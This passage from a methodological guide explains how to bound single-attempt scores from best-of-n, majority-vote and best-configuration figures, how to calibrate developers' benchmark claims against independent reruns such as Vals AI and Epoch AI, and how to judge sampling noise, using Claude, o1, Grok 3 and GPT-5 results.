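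On ExpertCrowd-SWE, this method can rank Opus 5.5 against Fable 5.1, but not Astra against Fable 5.1. Suppose the only scores available were Fable 5.1's best-of-five score of 66.7% and the other two models' averages. Opus 5.5's average of 67.3% is already higher than 66.7%, so its best-of-five score must be too. Astra's average is 63.7%, so its best-of-five score could be anywhere from 63.7% to 99.4%, and the right entry is "order unknown". Comparing Astra's average directly with Fable 5.1's best-of-five score would put Fable 5.1 ahead, but Vrdoljak and colleagues report Astra's actual best-of-five score as 71.4%, which is higher than Fable 5.1's.

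## Undoing selection, voting and best-configuration reporting

Developers can also raise a score through best-of-n selection, majority voting or reporting only the best of several configurations. Unlike pass@k, these methods don't use the answer key to find a successful attempt. The range of possible pass@1 scores depends on which method was used.

### Best-of-n with a selector

Let B be a best-of-n score. A selector can pick a correct attempt only if there is one among the n, so B can't exceed pass@n. The Jensen bound for pass@k therefore also works for B:

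pass@1 ≥ 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n)

Pass@1 is at most B, the upper end of the range, only if the selector does at least as well as a random pick, which would score pass@1 on average. This is usually a safe assumption, because a developer is unlikely to advertise a selection method that lowered its score. But selectors do make mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites research in which wrong programs that passed the available unit tests limited the benefit of extra attempts, and the best number of attempts was often small.

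OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. From the 93% alone, one could infer only that pass@1 was between 0.3% and 93%.

The lower end is so low because the formula allows for a perfect selector, and real selectors fall well short of that. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested several selection methods with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. On coding problems, accuracy levelled off as selection used more compute. On a mathematics contest, the selected answers remained significantly less accurate than a perfect selector's would have been.

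A developer can show how good its selector is by publishing the result of a random pick as well. OpenAI did this for a version of o1 that entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points with OpenAI's selection strategy and would have averaged 156 with random submissions. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362. The selector's 57-point gain over random submissions was therefore about 28% of the 206-point gain from raising the limit.

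### Anthropic's high-compute scores

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, from May 2025, reports SWE-bench scores of 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. CalcSnippets, a small website, also lists "high-compute" scores of 79.4% and 80.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gives 77.2%, or 82.0% with parallel computing. The table also includes the Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores on 489 tasks.

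| Model | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Gain | Gain as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 points | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 points | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 points | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 points | 21% |

Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025) quotes Anthropic's fine print, which describes sampling several sequences and "selecting the single best via an internal scoring model". In the Hacker News thread *Claude 4*, a commenter called swyx quotes a passage saying the scoring model chose among "the remaining attempts", so Anthropic must already have discarded some. The commenter also points out that Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it sampled.

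Without knowing n, the number of attempts, we can't set a useful lower bound on pass@1. Sonnet 4's 80.2% would put pass@1 above 55.5% if n were 2, above 15.0% if it were 10, and above 1.6% if it were 100. If Anthropic hadn't published the single-attempt score, we would have to list pass@1 as "at most 80.2%".

Verdent's own test of Sonnet 4.5 is weak evidence that n, the number of attempts Anthropic selected from, was greater than three. On all 500 tasks, the model scored 76.1% on pass@1 and 81.2% on pass@3. Anthropic's selected score was 82.0%, and no selector can beat pass@n, so n must have been greater than three if the two harnesses were equally good. But Verdent's pass@1 is 1.1 points below Anthropic's, and a harness difference of that size could also explain why Anthropic's selected score is higher than Verdent's pass@3.

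Based on the granularity check, Anthropic probably ran the selection only once. If so, the selected scores are noisier than the averages beside them. Neither 72.5% nor 72.7% can come from one run of 500 tasks, so those scores are averages. All four selected scores match whole numbers of solved tasks (344 of 489, then 397, 401 and 410 of 500), so they could come from a single choice per task. Four unrelated percentages would all match whole numbers of tasks about one time in 16.

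The gains in the table give a rough estimate of pass@1 when a developer reports only a selected score. For a similar Claude model on SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 is probably 5 to 8 points lower than the selected score. This estimate comes from four models by one developer, so it shouldn't replace the bounds for other developers or benchmarks.

Some readers may want the selected score itself. Interconnects argues that users could benefit from Anthropic's method because, unlike pass@10, it doesn't need the answer key, but that a comparison meant for users should include such scores only if a product offers the same method. The selector also must not see the benchmark's hidden tests. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with eight candidate patches per SWE-bench task that used the hidden tests only for final scoring. If the selector could see those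 results, its score would be pass@8.

### Bounds for a majority vote

With enough votes, a model gets a question right if the correct answer is its most common one, even by a small margin, and wrong otherwise. Let C be the share of questions it gets right this way.

1. On a question the model wins, a single attempt may succeed up to 100% of the time.
2. On a question it loses, some wrong answer is at least as common as the right one, so a single attempt succeeds at most 50% of the time.
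3. Pass@1 is therefore at most C + (1 − C)/2, which equals (1 + C)/2.
4. If there are four options, the most common answer gets at least a quarter of the votes. A single attempt therefore succeeds at least 25% of the time on questions the model wins, and possibly never on the others, so pass@1 is at least C/4.

A voted score of 80% on four-option questions means pass@1 is between 20% and 90%. Open-ended questions give no useful lower bound on pass@1, because a right answer could win with 3% of the votes if the wrong answers were all different.

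With a limited number of votes, both bounds still hold for the share of individual votes that were correct, provided every vote goes to one of the four options. The model's true pass@1 can fall slightly outside the bounds because chance decides close votes.

Voting can also lower a score. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half, and its wrong answers to any given question are all the same. Its pass@1 is 65%. Five votes raise the score to 69%, but 33 votes give about 64%, and with more votes it falls towards 50%. The score rises at first because five votes are enough to get most of the easier questions right, then falls because it takes many more votes to get the harder ones consistently wrong. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found the same rise and fall in experiments and attributed it to the mix of easy and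 hard questions.

Voting can also change how models rank. In tests with two possible answers, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) found a case in which one model had lower single-attempt accuracy than another but higher accuracy after voting.

Voting removes only scattered errors, so its effect depends on the type of question. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that when panels of different models agreed unanimously, they were always right on two years of AIME problems but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. It attributes the GPQA errors to conventions and shortcuts that all the models shared, and notes that multiple choice forces wrong answers to coincide. Repeated attempts by a single model probably share even more errors.

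### A misleading reversal in OpenAI's o1 table

OpenAI's o1 post reports both pass@1 and cons@64, so the effect of voting is visible. On AIME, voting over 64 samples raised o1's score from 74.4% to 83.3%. On GPQA Diamond, o1 leads the earlier o1-preview by 77.3% to 73.3% on pass@1, but the table shows o1-preview ahead after voting, by 78.3% to 78.0%.

The subject scores in the same table contradict that reversal. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, of which 19 are in biology, 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics. The voted subject scores correspond to these numbers of questions won:

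| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Total | Recomputed | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 40 | 59 | 111 | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 14 | 56 | 77 | 147 | 74.2% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 13 | 61 | 81 | 155 | 78.3% | 78.0% |

The same weighting also reproduces all three models' overall pass@1 scores. The 78.3% printed for o1-preview matches the score calculated from o1's subject results, so OpenAI may have put it in the wrong column, although that wouldn't explain the 78.0%. In the recomputed figures, voting added about one point to each of the two models, and o1 stays ahead.

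In biology, voting reversed the ranking of o1 and o1-preview. It lowered o1 from 69.2% to 68.4% and raised o1-preview from 65.9% to 73.7%. But o1-preview's lead after voting is a single question, so it is no evidence that o1-preview knows more biology.

### Consensus@32 and the expert baseline

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI used consensus@32 for the multiple-choice questions on biological risk in its tests of o3 and o4-mini. One of these tests covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. According to OpenAI, every model it plotted except o3-mini scored above 63%, and none exceeded 80%. If the questions have four options and one right answer, a consensus score in that range is compatible with a pass@1 anywhere from about 16% to 90%.

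The answer format could widen the range further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a multiple-response format for this test. If a model can select one or more of four options, there are 15 possible answers, and the lower bound drops from C/4 to C/15.

The human baselines also mix voted and individual scores. The 80% is a voted score because it grades the experts' consensus, which the same paper defines as their most common answer. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives the median expert's score as 57%. The 80% is therefore the closer comparison for a voted model score, and the 57% for a pass@1 score. The 63% in the later card is the 80th percentile of individual experts, so comparing it with consensus@32 compares an individual score with a voted one. Even the 80% isn't an exact match for a voted model score, because different experts are less likely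 to share a misconception than 32 answers from one model.

OpenAI has also changed the number of votes. The *GPT-4o* system card reports 69% with consensus@10 on a tacit-knowledge test. A reader can't adjust that score to 32 votes without item-level results, because the extra votes could raise or lower it.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025 at the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The dispute was about which rival scores xAI had set beside it. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports these figures:

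| Model | pass@1 | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not given |

An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing its voted scores with o3-mini's pass@1. On pass@1, o3-mini leads Grok 3 by 9.3 points and Grok 3 mini by 4.6. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that xAI had copied OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's o1 charts did show cons@64 as shaded regions above the solid pass@1 bars. But Data Phoenix notes that OpenAI later gave the voted score to the losing model, to show that o3-mini's single attempt beat the older o1 even after a vote. xAI gave the voted score to the apparent winner, which doesn't support the same kind of conclusion.

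The voted scores alone don't determine the pass@1 ranking. Grok 3's voted score of 93.3% implies only that its pass@1 is at most 96.7%. Nor does pass@1 determine the ranking on cons@64. With a pass@1 of 86.6%, o3-mini would get at least 73.2% of the problems right by majority vote (2 × 86.6 − 100), and perhaps all of them, so the order on cons@64 is unknown. Grok 3 mini is ahead of Grok 3 on pass@1 but behind it after voting.

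One vote on each of the 30 problems can't produce Grok 3 mini's score of 90.8%. xAI may have averaged several votes per problem (109 correct out of 120 would fit) or given partial credit for ties.

The objection applies to one contest and doesn't show that Grok 3 was weaker in general. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outperformed o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

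### Choosing the best of several configurations

When a developer tests several snapshots, prompts or effort levels and reports the highest score, that score reflects luck as well as ability. The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance variation. If m configurations are equally able and their noise is independent and roughly bell-shaped, the highest score will on average exceed their shared true score by about 0.56 standard errors for m = 2, 1.03 for m = 4 and 1.54 for m = 10. With a standard error of 2 points, choosing the best of four adds 2.1 points on average, and the best of ten adds 3.1.

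The relevant standard error measures the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Every configuration is tested on those tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't favor the highest one.

*SWE-bench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model averaged 59.0% over five runs on a version of the benchmark with images, with individual runs ranging from 56.4% to 61.4%. Reporting only the best run would have raised the score by 2.4 points through noise alone.

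The same calculation applies to Sonnet 4.6's altered prompt, which raised its SWE-bench score from 79.6% to 80.2%. If each score averaged ten runs, its standard error would be at most about 0.57 points. The scores of two equally good prompts would then differ by an average of up to 0.64 points, so the 0.6-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The full correction is too large when the configurations really differ in ability. Suppose two configurations each have a standard error of 2 points. If they are equally able, choosing the higher score adds 1.1 points on average. If one is truly 2 points better, the higher score overstates the better configuration's true score by only 0.4 points. If it is 6 points better, the overstatement falls to about 0.02, because the developer picks the better configuration nearly every time.

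Real differences of that size occur. Anthropic's *Infrastructure noise* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Changing the effort level can also produce a real difference in scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) bases the model's "High" cybersecurity rating on tests at "xhigh" effort, although customers get the model at low effort. Adjusting those results by a multiple of the standard error would not convert them into low-effort scores.

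In Sonnet 4.6's danger tests, Anthropic often reported the highest score from at least four snapshots, so the correction for luck could be 1.03 standard errors or more. But Anthropic also observed that different snapshots were stronger in different areas, and the one without safeguards had an obvious advantage on questions that the others refused. Some of the top snapshot's lead may therefore be real, so the full correction is best treated as the most that luck would add on average. The adjusted score then ranges from the printed score minus the full correction up to the printed score.

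### Which bounds to use

In this table, B is a best-of-n score, C a voted score, S the best score among m configurations, and SE the standard error of one configuration's score.

| Rule reported | Range | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n known | pass@1 from 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n) to B | Independent attempts; selector no worse than random |
| Best-of-n, n unknown | pass@1 from 0 to B | Selector no worse than random |
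| Majority vote, four options | pass@1 from C/4 to (1 + C)/2 | Many votes, each for one option |
| Majority vote, open answers | pass@1 from 0 to (1 + C)/2 | Many votes |
| Best of 4 configurations | Best configuration's true score from S − 1.03 SE to S, on average | Independent noise of equal size; lower end if all are equally able |
| Best of 10 configurations | Best configuration's true score from S − 1.54 SE to S, on average | Same as for 4 |

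## Calibrating developer scores against outside reruns

After a reader restores excluded tasks and corrects for repeated attempts, two scores may still come from different harnesses, and no formula converts scores from one harness to another. But if an independent tester has rerun several of a developer's models in a single harness, the reader can calculate how much higher the developer's own scores usually are. Subtracting that difference from the developer's score for a model the tester hasn't run gives an estimate of the score the tester would have found.

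Exam boards do something similar when students sit different versions of a test. They look at people who took both versions, work out how much easier one was, and adjust everyone else's marks. Testing specialists call this linking. Here, the models that both parties have tested play the part of those students, and they are known as anchor models. The relation is

developer score = common-scale score + developer offset + error

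The common-scale score is the model's score from the outside tester. The offset is how much higher the developer's scores usually are than the tester's, and the error is whatever remains, including chance. The outside tester's harness has its own faults, so the common scale doesn't give true scores, but it is useful because the same faults apply to every model.

### The steps

1. **Match the tests.** Each pair of scores should have the same model snapshot, reasoning effort, benchmark version and scoring rule. The harnesses will differ between the two parties, but each party should have used one harness throughout. Snapshots matter because OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that most scores vary by a few points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run.
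2. **Convert both scores to log-odds.** The log-odds of a score s, written as a fraction, is ln(s/(1 − s)). On a multiple-choice test, first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.
3. **Fit the offset.** Subtract the outside log-odds from the developer's for each anchor, and average the differences.
4. **Check that the offset is constant.** It shouldn't rise or fall with the model's score, its release date or its type.
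5. **Leave one anchor out.** Predict its outside score from the other anchors, compare the prediction with the real result, and repeat for every anchor.
6. **Carry the uncertainty forward.** Report a range for the new model, based on how much the offsets vary.

Log-odds are useful because the same gap in points can't apply across the whole scale. A developer's score can't be 7 points above an outside score of 95%, because it would exceed 100%. An offset of 0.3 in log-odds lowers a developer's 57.4% by 7.4 points, to 50.0%, but lowers 90.0% by only 3.0 points, to 87.0%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, and scores near those limits make poor anchors because one more solved task changes the log-odds a lot.

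Suppose five anchors have offsets of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.32 (invented figures). The average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.038. If the developer reports 90% for a new model, the estimate on the common scale is 87.0%. The 95% range, calculated with the multiplier for five anchors in the table below, is 85.6% to 88.2%.

### How many anchors are enough

If the offsets of m anchors have a standard deviation of s, the range for a new model extends t × s × √(1 + 1/m) on either side of the estimate. The value of t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few anchors.

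| Anchors | Multiple of s on either side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |

With one anchor, a reader can calculate an offset but can't tell whether it is constant. With two, the range is almost always too wide to be useful. Three is the minimum worth using, mainly because it makes the leave-one-out test possible, and five is a sensible target if a reader intends to rely on the correction. The anchors should all come from the same developer, benchmark and outside harness, and their scores should lie on both sides of the new model's score. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the anchors, and adding more anchors from an older generation doesn't guarantee that.

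### OpenAI and Vals AI on SWE-bench Verified

In August 2025, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* reported results for 13 models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every model used the same publicly available harness, SWE-agent, with the same tools and at most 150 steps per task. Three of OpenAI's models can be used for calibration, because OpenAI published its own scores for them that month.

| Model | Developer's score | Outside score | Offset in points | Offset in log-odds | Outside score predicted from the other two |
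|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.1% | 49.8% | 19.3 | 0.81 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 47.4% | 7.2 | 0.29 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 68.8% | 6.1 | 0.30 | 63.2% |

No single correction fits all three. The prediction for o3 is 12.7 points too high, and the other two are 6.6 and 5.6 points too low. In OpenAI's results, o3 leads GPT-4.1 by 14.5 points, but in Vals AI's it leads by 2.4.

OpenAI reports 54.7% for GPT-5 nano. In the full calibration, subtracting the average offset of 0.47 logits gives an estimate of 43% in Vals AI's harness, but the 95% range runs from 15% to 77%. These anchors don't support a more precise estimate, so it is better to record the outside score as unknown.

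The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out can't account for the gap between the two offsets. Even if o3 had failed all of them and GPT-4.1 had solved them all, the offsets would still be 6.8 points apart. Random variation is also too small to explain the gap, although *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single runs of this benchmark can differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

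The tests weren't well matched. OpenAI ran o3 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, while Vals AI used each provider's default settings apart from the token limit, and GPT-5's default is medium effort. This difference in effort doesn't explain why o3 lost three times as many points as GPT-5. The extra prompt that GPT-5 received makes the gap harder to explain, because GPT-5's offset would probably have been even smaller without it. OpenAI reports that the same prompt didn't help o3.

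The most likely cause is that something in OpenAI's harness raised o3's score much more than the other two models' scores, or that something in SWE-agent lowered it more. The published facts don't show which. Although the other two log-odds offsets agree almost perfectly, dropping o3 as an outlier would help only if the reader knew that the next model would behave like GPT-5 and not like o3, and the reader can't tell that from a developer's score.

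Anthropic's offset isn't constant either. Vals AI later switched to mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness that gives the model only a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0% with it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.4%, while Anthropic's own scores were 77.2% and 79.6%. The offset therefore fell from 7.2 points to 2.2 within one generation. Applying Sonnet 4.5's log-odds offset to Sonnet 4.6 would have predicted a Vals AI score of 72.9%, 4.5 points too low.

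### What moves a rerun

The choice of harness affects scores most on tests of agents. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moves GPT-5's SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, and that the effect is especially large for weaker models. Consistent with this, GPT-5 mini scored 10.2 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenAI's harness, while GPT-5 scored 5.9 points lower. But GPT-4.1, the weakest of the three anchors in the table, had one of the smaller offsets.

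A developer's own product isn't always the harness in which its model scores highest. Vals AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, 76.2% with Factory and 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex, 6.2 points below the mini-SWE-agent score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code, a difference of 2.8 points. GPT-5's score hardly changed when Vals AI replaced SWE-agent (68.8%) with mini-SWE-agent (69.0%). Because the harness can affect the score, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent, not for the model alone.

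Outside testers also change their harnesses. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified tests and reran key models. The models' scores rose significantly, and Epoch AI's default chart now shows only results from the new version. The changelog doesn't give the size of the increase, so a reader can't adjust the older scores to match. An offset fitted to Epoch AI's 2025 results would be too large for a model tested after the upgrade, even if the developer had changed nothing.

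Two outside testers using the same harness can also get different results. The SWE-bench team (2025) ran the GPT-5 family with mini-SWE-agent and found that GPT-5 mini scored about 5 points below GPT-5. Vals AI used the same harness and found a difference of 8.2 points. It is safer to take all the anchors from one tester than to fill in missing ones with another's scores.

Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company investigated a mismatch between its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model at six resource levels, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap.

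Most of the 6-point gain from lifting the cap came after resources had already reached three times the recommended amount. Tripling the resources from the recommended level cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in score was within the range expected by chance, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely cut infrastructure failures by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. The extra resources had made the test easier by letting the model use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

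Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction in its other models but varied in size, so a difference in resources can't be treated as a fixed offset. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, raising the memory to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

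Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processors and memory for version 4.0. That should make later reruns easier to compare. But the new version includes repaired tasks and omits some that had become too easy, so anchors from version 3.0 don't apply to it.

How the tester accesses the model is another source of error, particularly for open models that many companies host. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short or refused requests because of traffic limits. One host didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, which then performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service test, depending on which programming interface the tester uses. In such cases, a large offset results from a faulty rerun and is weak evidence about the developer's score.

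### GPQA Diamond, where the scores agree

Calibration works much better on GPQA Diamond, which needs no agent harness. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its scores with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
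| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. But its standard errors are 2.0 to 3.2 points, so the test could only detect a developer's score that was about 4 to 6 points too high. Excluding Mistral, whose published score came from a third party it endorsed, six of the seven developer scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. Developers' scores may run slightly high, but not by enough to matter in most comparisons. A reader can use the published scores unchanged and treat gaps of a point or two as unsettled.

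The agreement doesn't extend to every model. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings such as the prompt and temperature. Modern reasoning models seem less sensitive to these settings. When Epoch AI varied both for GPT-OSS, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and chance could explain that range on a test this small.

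### How often the parties disagree

Reuel and colleagues audited published results and found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the audit's threshold of 0.05, or five percentage points. The rate was only 7.2% across all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, so the 51.9% figure shouldn't be applied to benchmark scores in general.

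The threshold is the same for every benchmark and doesn't account for chance. On a 30-problem mathematics contest, two problems are worth 6.7 points, so two careful testers' scores could easily differ by more than the threshold. The 51.9% is a good reason to check for a second measurement, but it doesn't show which party got the higher score or how to correct for the difference.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?*, a research fellowship project by Sam Donahue, compared 194 matched pairs of developer and independent scores. The developers' scores were on average 5.0 points higher, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. Donahue used a language model to help match the names of models and benchmarks, then checked whether each pair had the same model variant, benchmark version and test method. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, an audit of the project found 27 problems with its methods, including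 a bias towards reasoning models when choosing variants.

Subtracting 5 points from every developer's score would be a mistake even if that average were exact. It would overcorrect GPT-5's score on GPQA Diamond, where the difference was 1.2 points, and remove only about a quarter of o3's difference on SWE-bench. An average over many developers and benchmarks can show that scores are typically somewhat high, but it may not be accurate for any particular score.

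### Rivals' models in a developer's own card

Developers sometimes run their competitors' models and print the results beside their own. These reruns can also serve as anchors, and they often appear on launch day, before any independent tester has finished. But they aren't common. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found only eight in which the developers had rerun the comparison models under one set-up. Two language models classified the reports, and a third settled disagreements. A score that a developer copied from a rival's launch post can't be an anchor, because it is the rival's own measurement.

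The developer wants its own model to win, and it can produce a misleading result without doing anything dishonest. Engineers spend months adapting a harness to their own model and may spend only a few hours on a rival's. Anthropic's multilingual tests of Sonnet 4.6, for example, used unequal effort settings. A rival's low score in such a table may therefore come from neglect, and a reader who used it as an anchor would wrongly conclude that the rival had inflated its own figures.

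If two developers have each tested the other's model, the reader can remove part of this bias. Suppose developer A reports 80% for its own model and 70% for B's, while developer B reports 78% for its own model and 74% for A's (again invented). A's model leads by 10 points in A's card and trails by 4 in B's. If each model gains the same amount from its home harness, averaging the two leads cancels that gain and puts A's model ahead by 3 points. The implied home advantage is 7 points, more than twice the lead, so the order is far from certain. The ranking is much safer when the same model leads in both cards.

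When only one card is available, the most useful result is one that goes against the developer's interest. If developer A's own table shows developer B's model ahead, that lead can't be explained by A putting too little effort into testing B's model.

### Joint scaling

A more ambitious approach is to fit many models and benchmarks at once. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which adapts a statistical model from educational testing:

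score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

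The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after adjustments for guessing and known errors. This minimum applies to the number of benchmarks per model, not the number of anchor models needed to fit an offset.

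The equation has no term for who ran the test, so the index can't remove a developer's offset. Epoch AI deals with this mainly through its choice of data, running 13 of the benchmarks itself and taking another 32 from outside leaderboards. It acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering scores, and it relies on these other sources to limit the bias. The remaining 14 have developer-reported scores. Most are old language tests, but one is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that developers use to assess danger. When a model has scores from several effort levels or hosts, the index takes the highest, which brings back some of the upward bias from choosing the best configuration.

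A model's real score may exceed the index's prediction because the model is especially good at the skill being tested, so a gap between the two does not show that the developer inflated the score. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image-based test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They see this as weak evidence that the companies specialise in different skills.

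Joint scaling is also too imprecise to recover a single missing score. In one results table, Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 144.4 to 153.0. That interval corresponds to scores from about 48% to 65% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a shallow slope, and from about 45% to 83% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Some of that width is probably shared uncertainty about the scale, since the same table also gives an interval for GPT-5. Comparisons between two models may therefore be more precise.

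The result also depends on which scores go in. In *About This Project*, Donahue (2026) estimates the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at 3 to 5% with the ECI, but 1.4% with a similar index built only from third-party results. Sparse connections between data sets also cause problems. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, says that Anthropic's internal version of the index isn't comparable with the public one because too little links Anthropic's private benchmarks to Epoch AI's data.

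The ECI is better for judging which of two models is stronger overall, especially if they share few benchmarks. Anchor calibration is for a single score on a single benchmark, and a reader can use it only when the developer's offset has stayed steady across at least three models.

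## Testing whether a gap exceeds sampling noise

Two scores that measure the same thing in similar harnesses can still differ by chance. On a benchmark of 198 questions, one lucky answer adds about half a percentage point. This check comes after the others because noise formulas account only for chance, not for excluded tasks, a harness that raises scores or a developer's choice of its best configuration.

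Luck affects a benchmark score in two ways. There is attempt noise, because a model that tries the same task twice may pass once and fail once. There is also task noise, because the benchmark could have used other, equally suitable tasks on which the model would have done better or worse. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two with an example. Of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Since there is no attempt noise, B is certainly better on this test. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, either score could easily move by 5 points, so B's lead is almost no evidence that it is better at this kind of work.

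### The dispute over fixed benchmarks

Researchers disagree about whether an error bar should include task noise when everyone uses the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite population, because the aim is to measure an underlying skill. On this view, every score has task noise, however often the developer repeats the test. Wang agrees, except where the particular questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. Terminal-Bench bases its intervals on the spread between repeated attempts, which Wang calls incorrect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, instead advises readers to treat such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

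*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) argues instead that differences in difficulty between problems aren't sampling noise, because anyone who repeated a comparison on a published benchmark would use the same problems. In Ye's extreme case, a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores exactly 50% every time, yet the usual formula still gives it a margin of error. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on business software, states that its task set is fixed and that its reported interval, based on five full runs, covers only run-to-run variation.

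The two sides mostly defend different claims. Pass@1 on the full task set describes one benchmark, so the margin for a recomputed score should cover attempt noise only. A buyer will use the model on other tasks, so they need to allow for task noise as well. Even a margin that covers both is only a rough guide, because benchmark authors rarely draw tasks at random from the work that buyers do. The disclosure record should therefore state which kinds of noise a margin includes.

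### Standard errors from published figures

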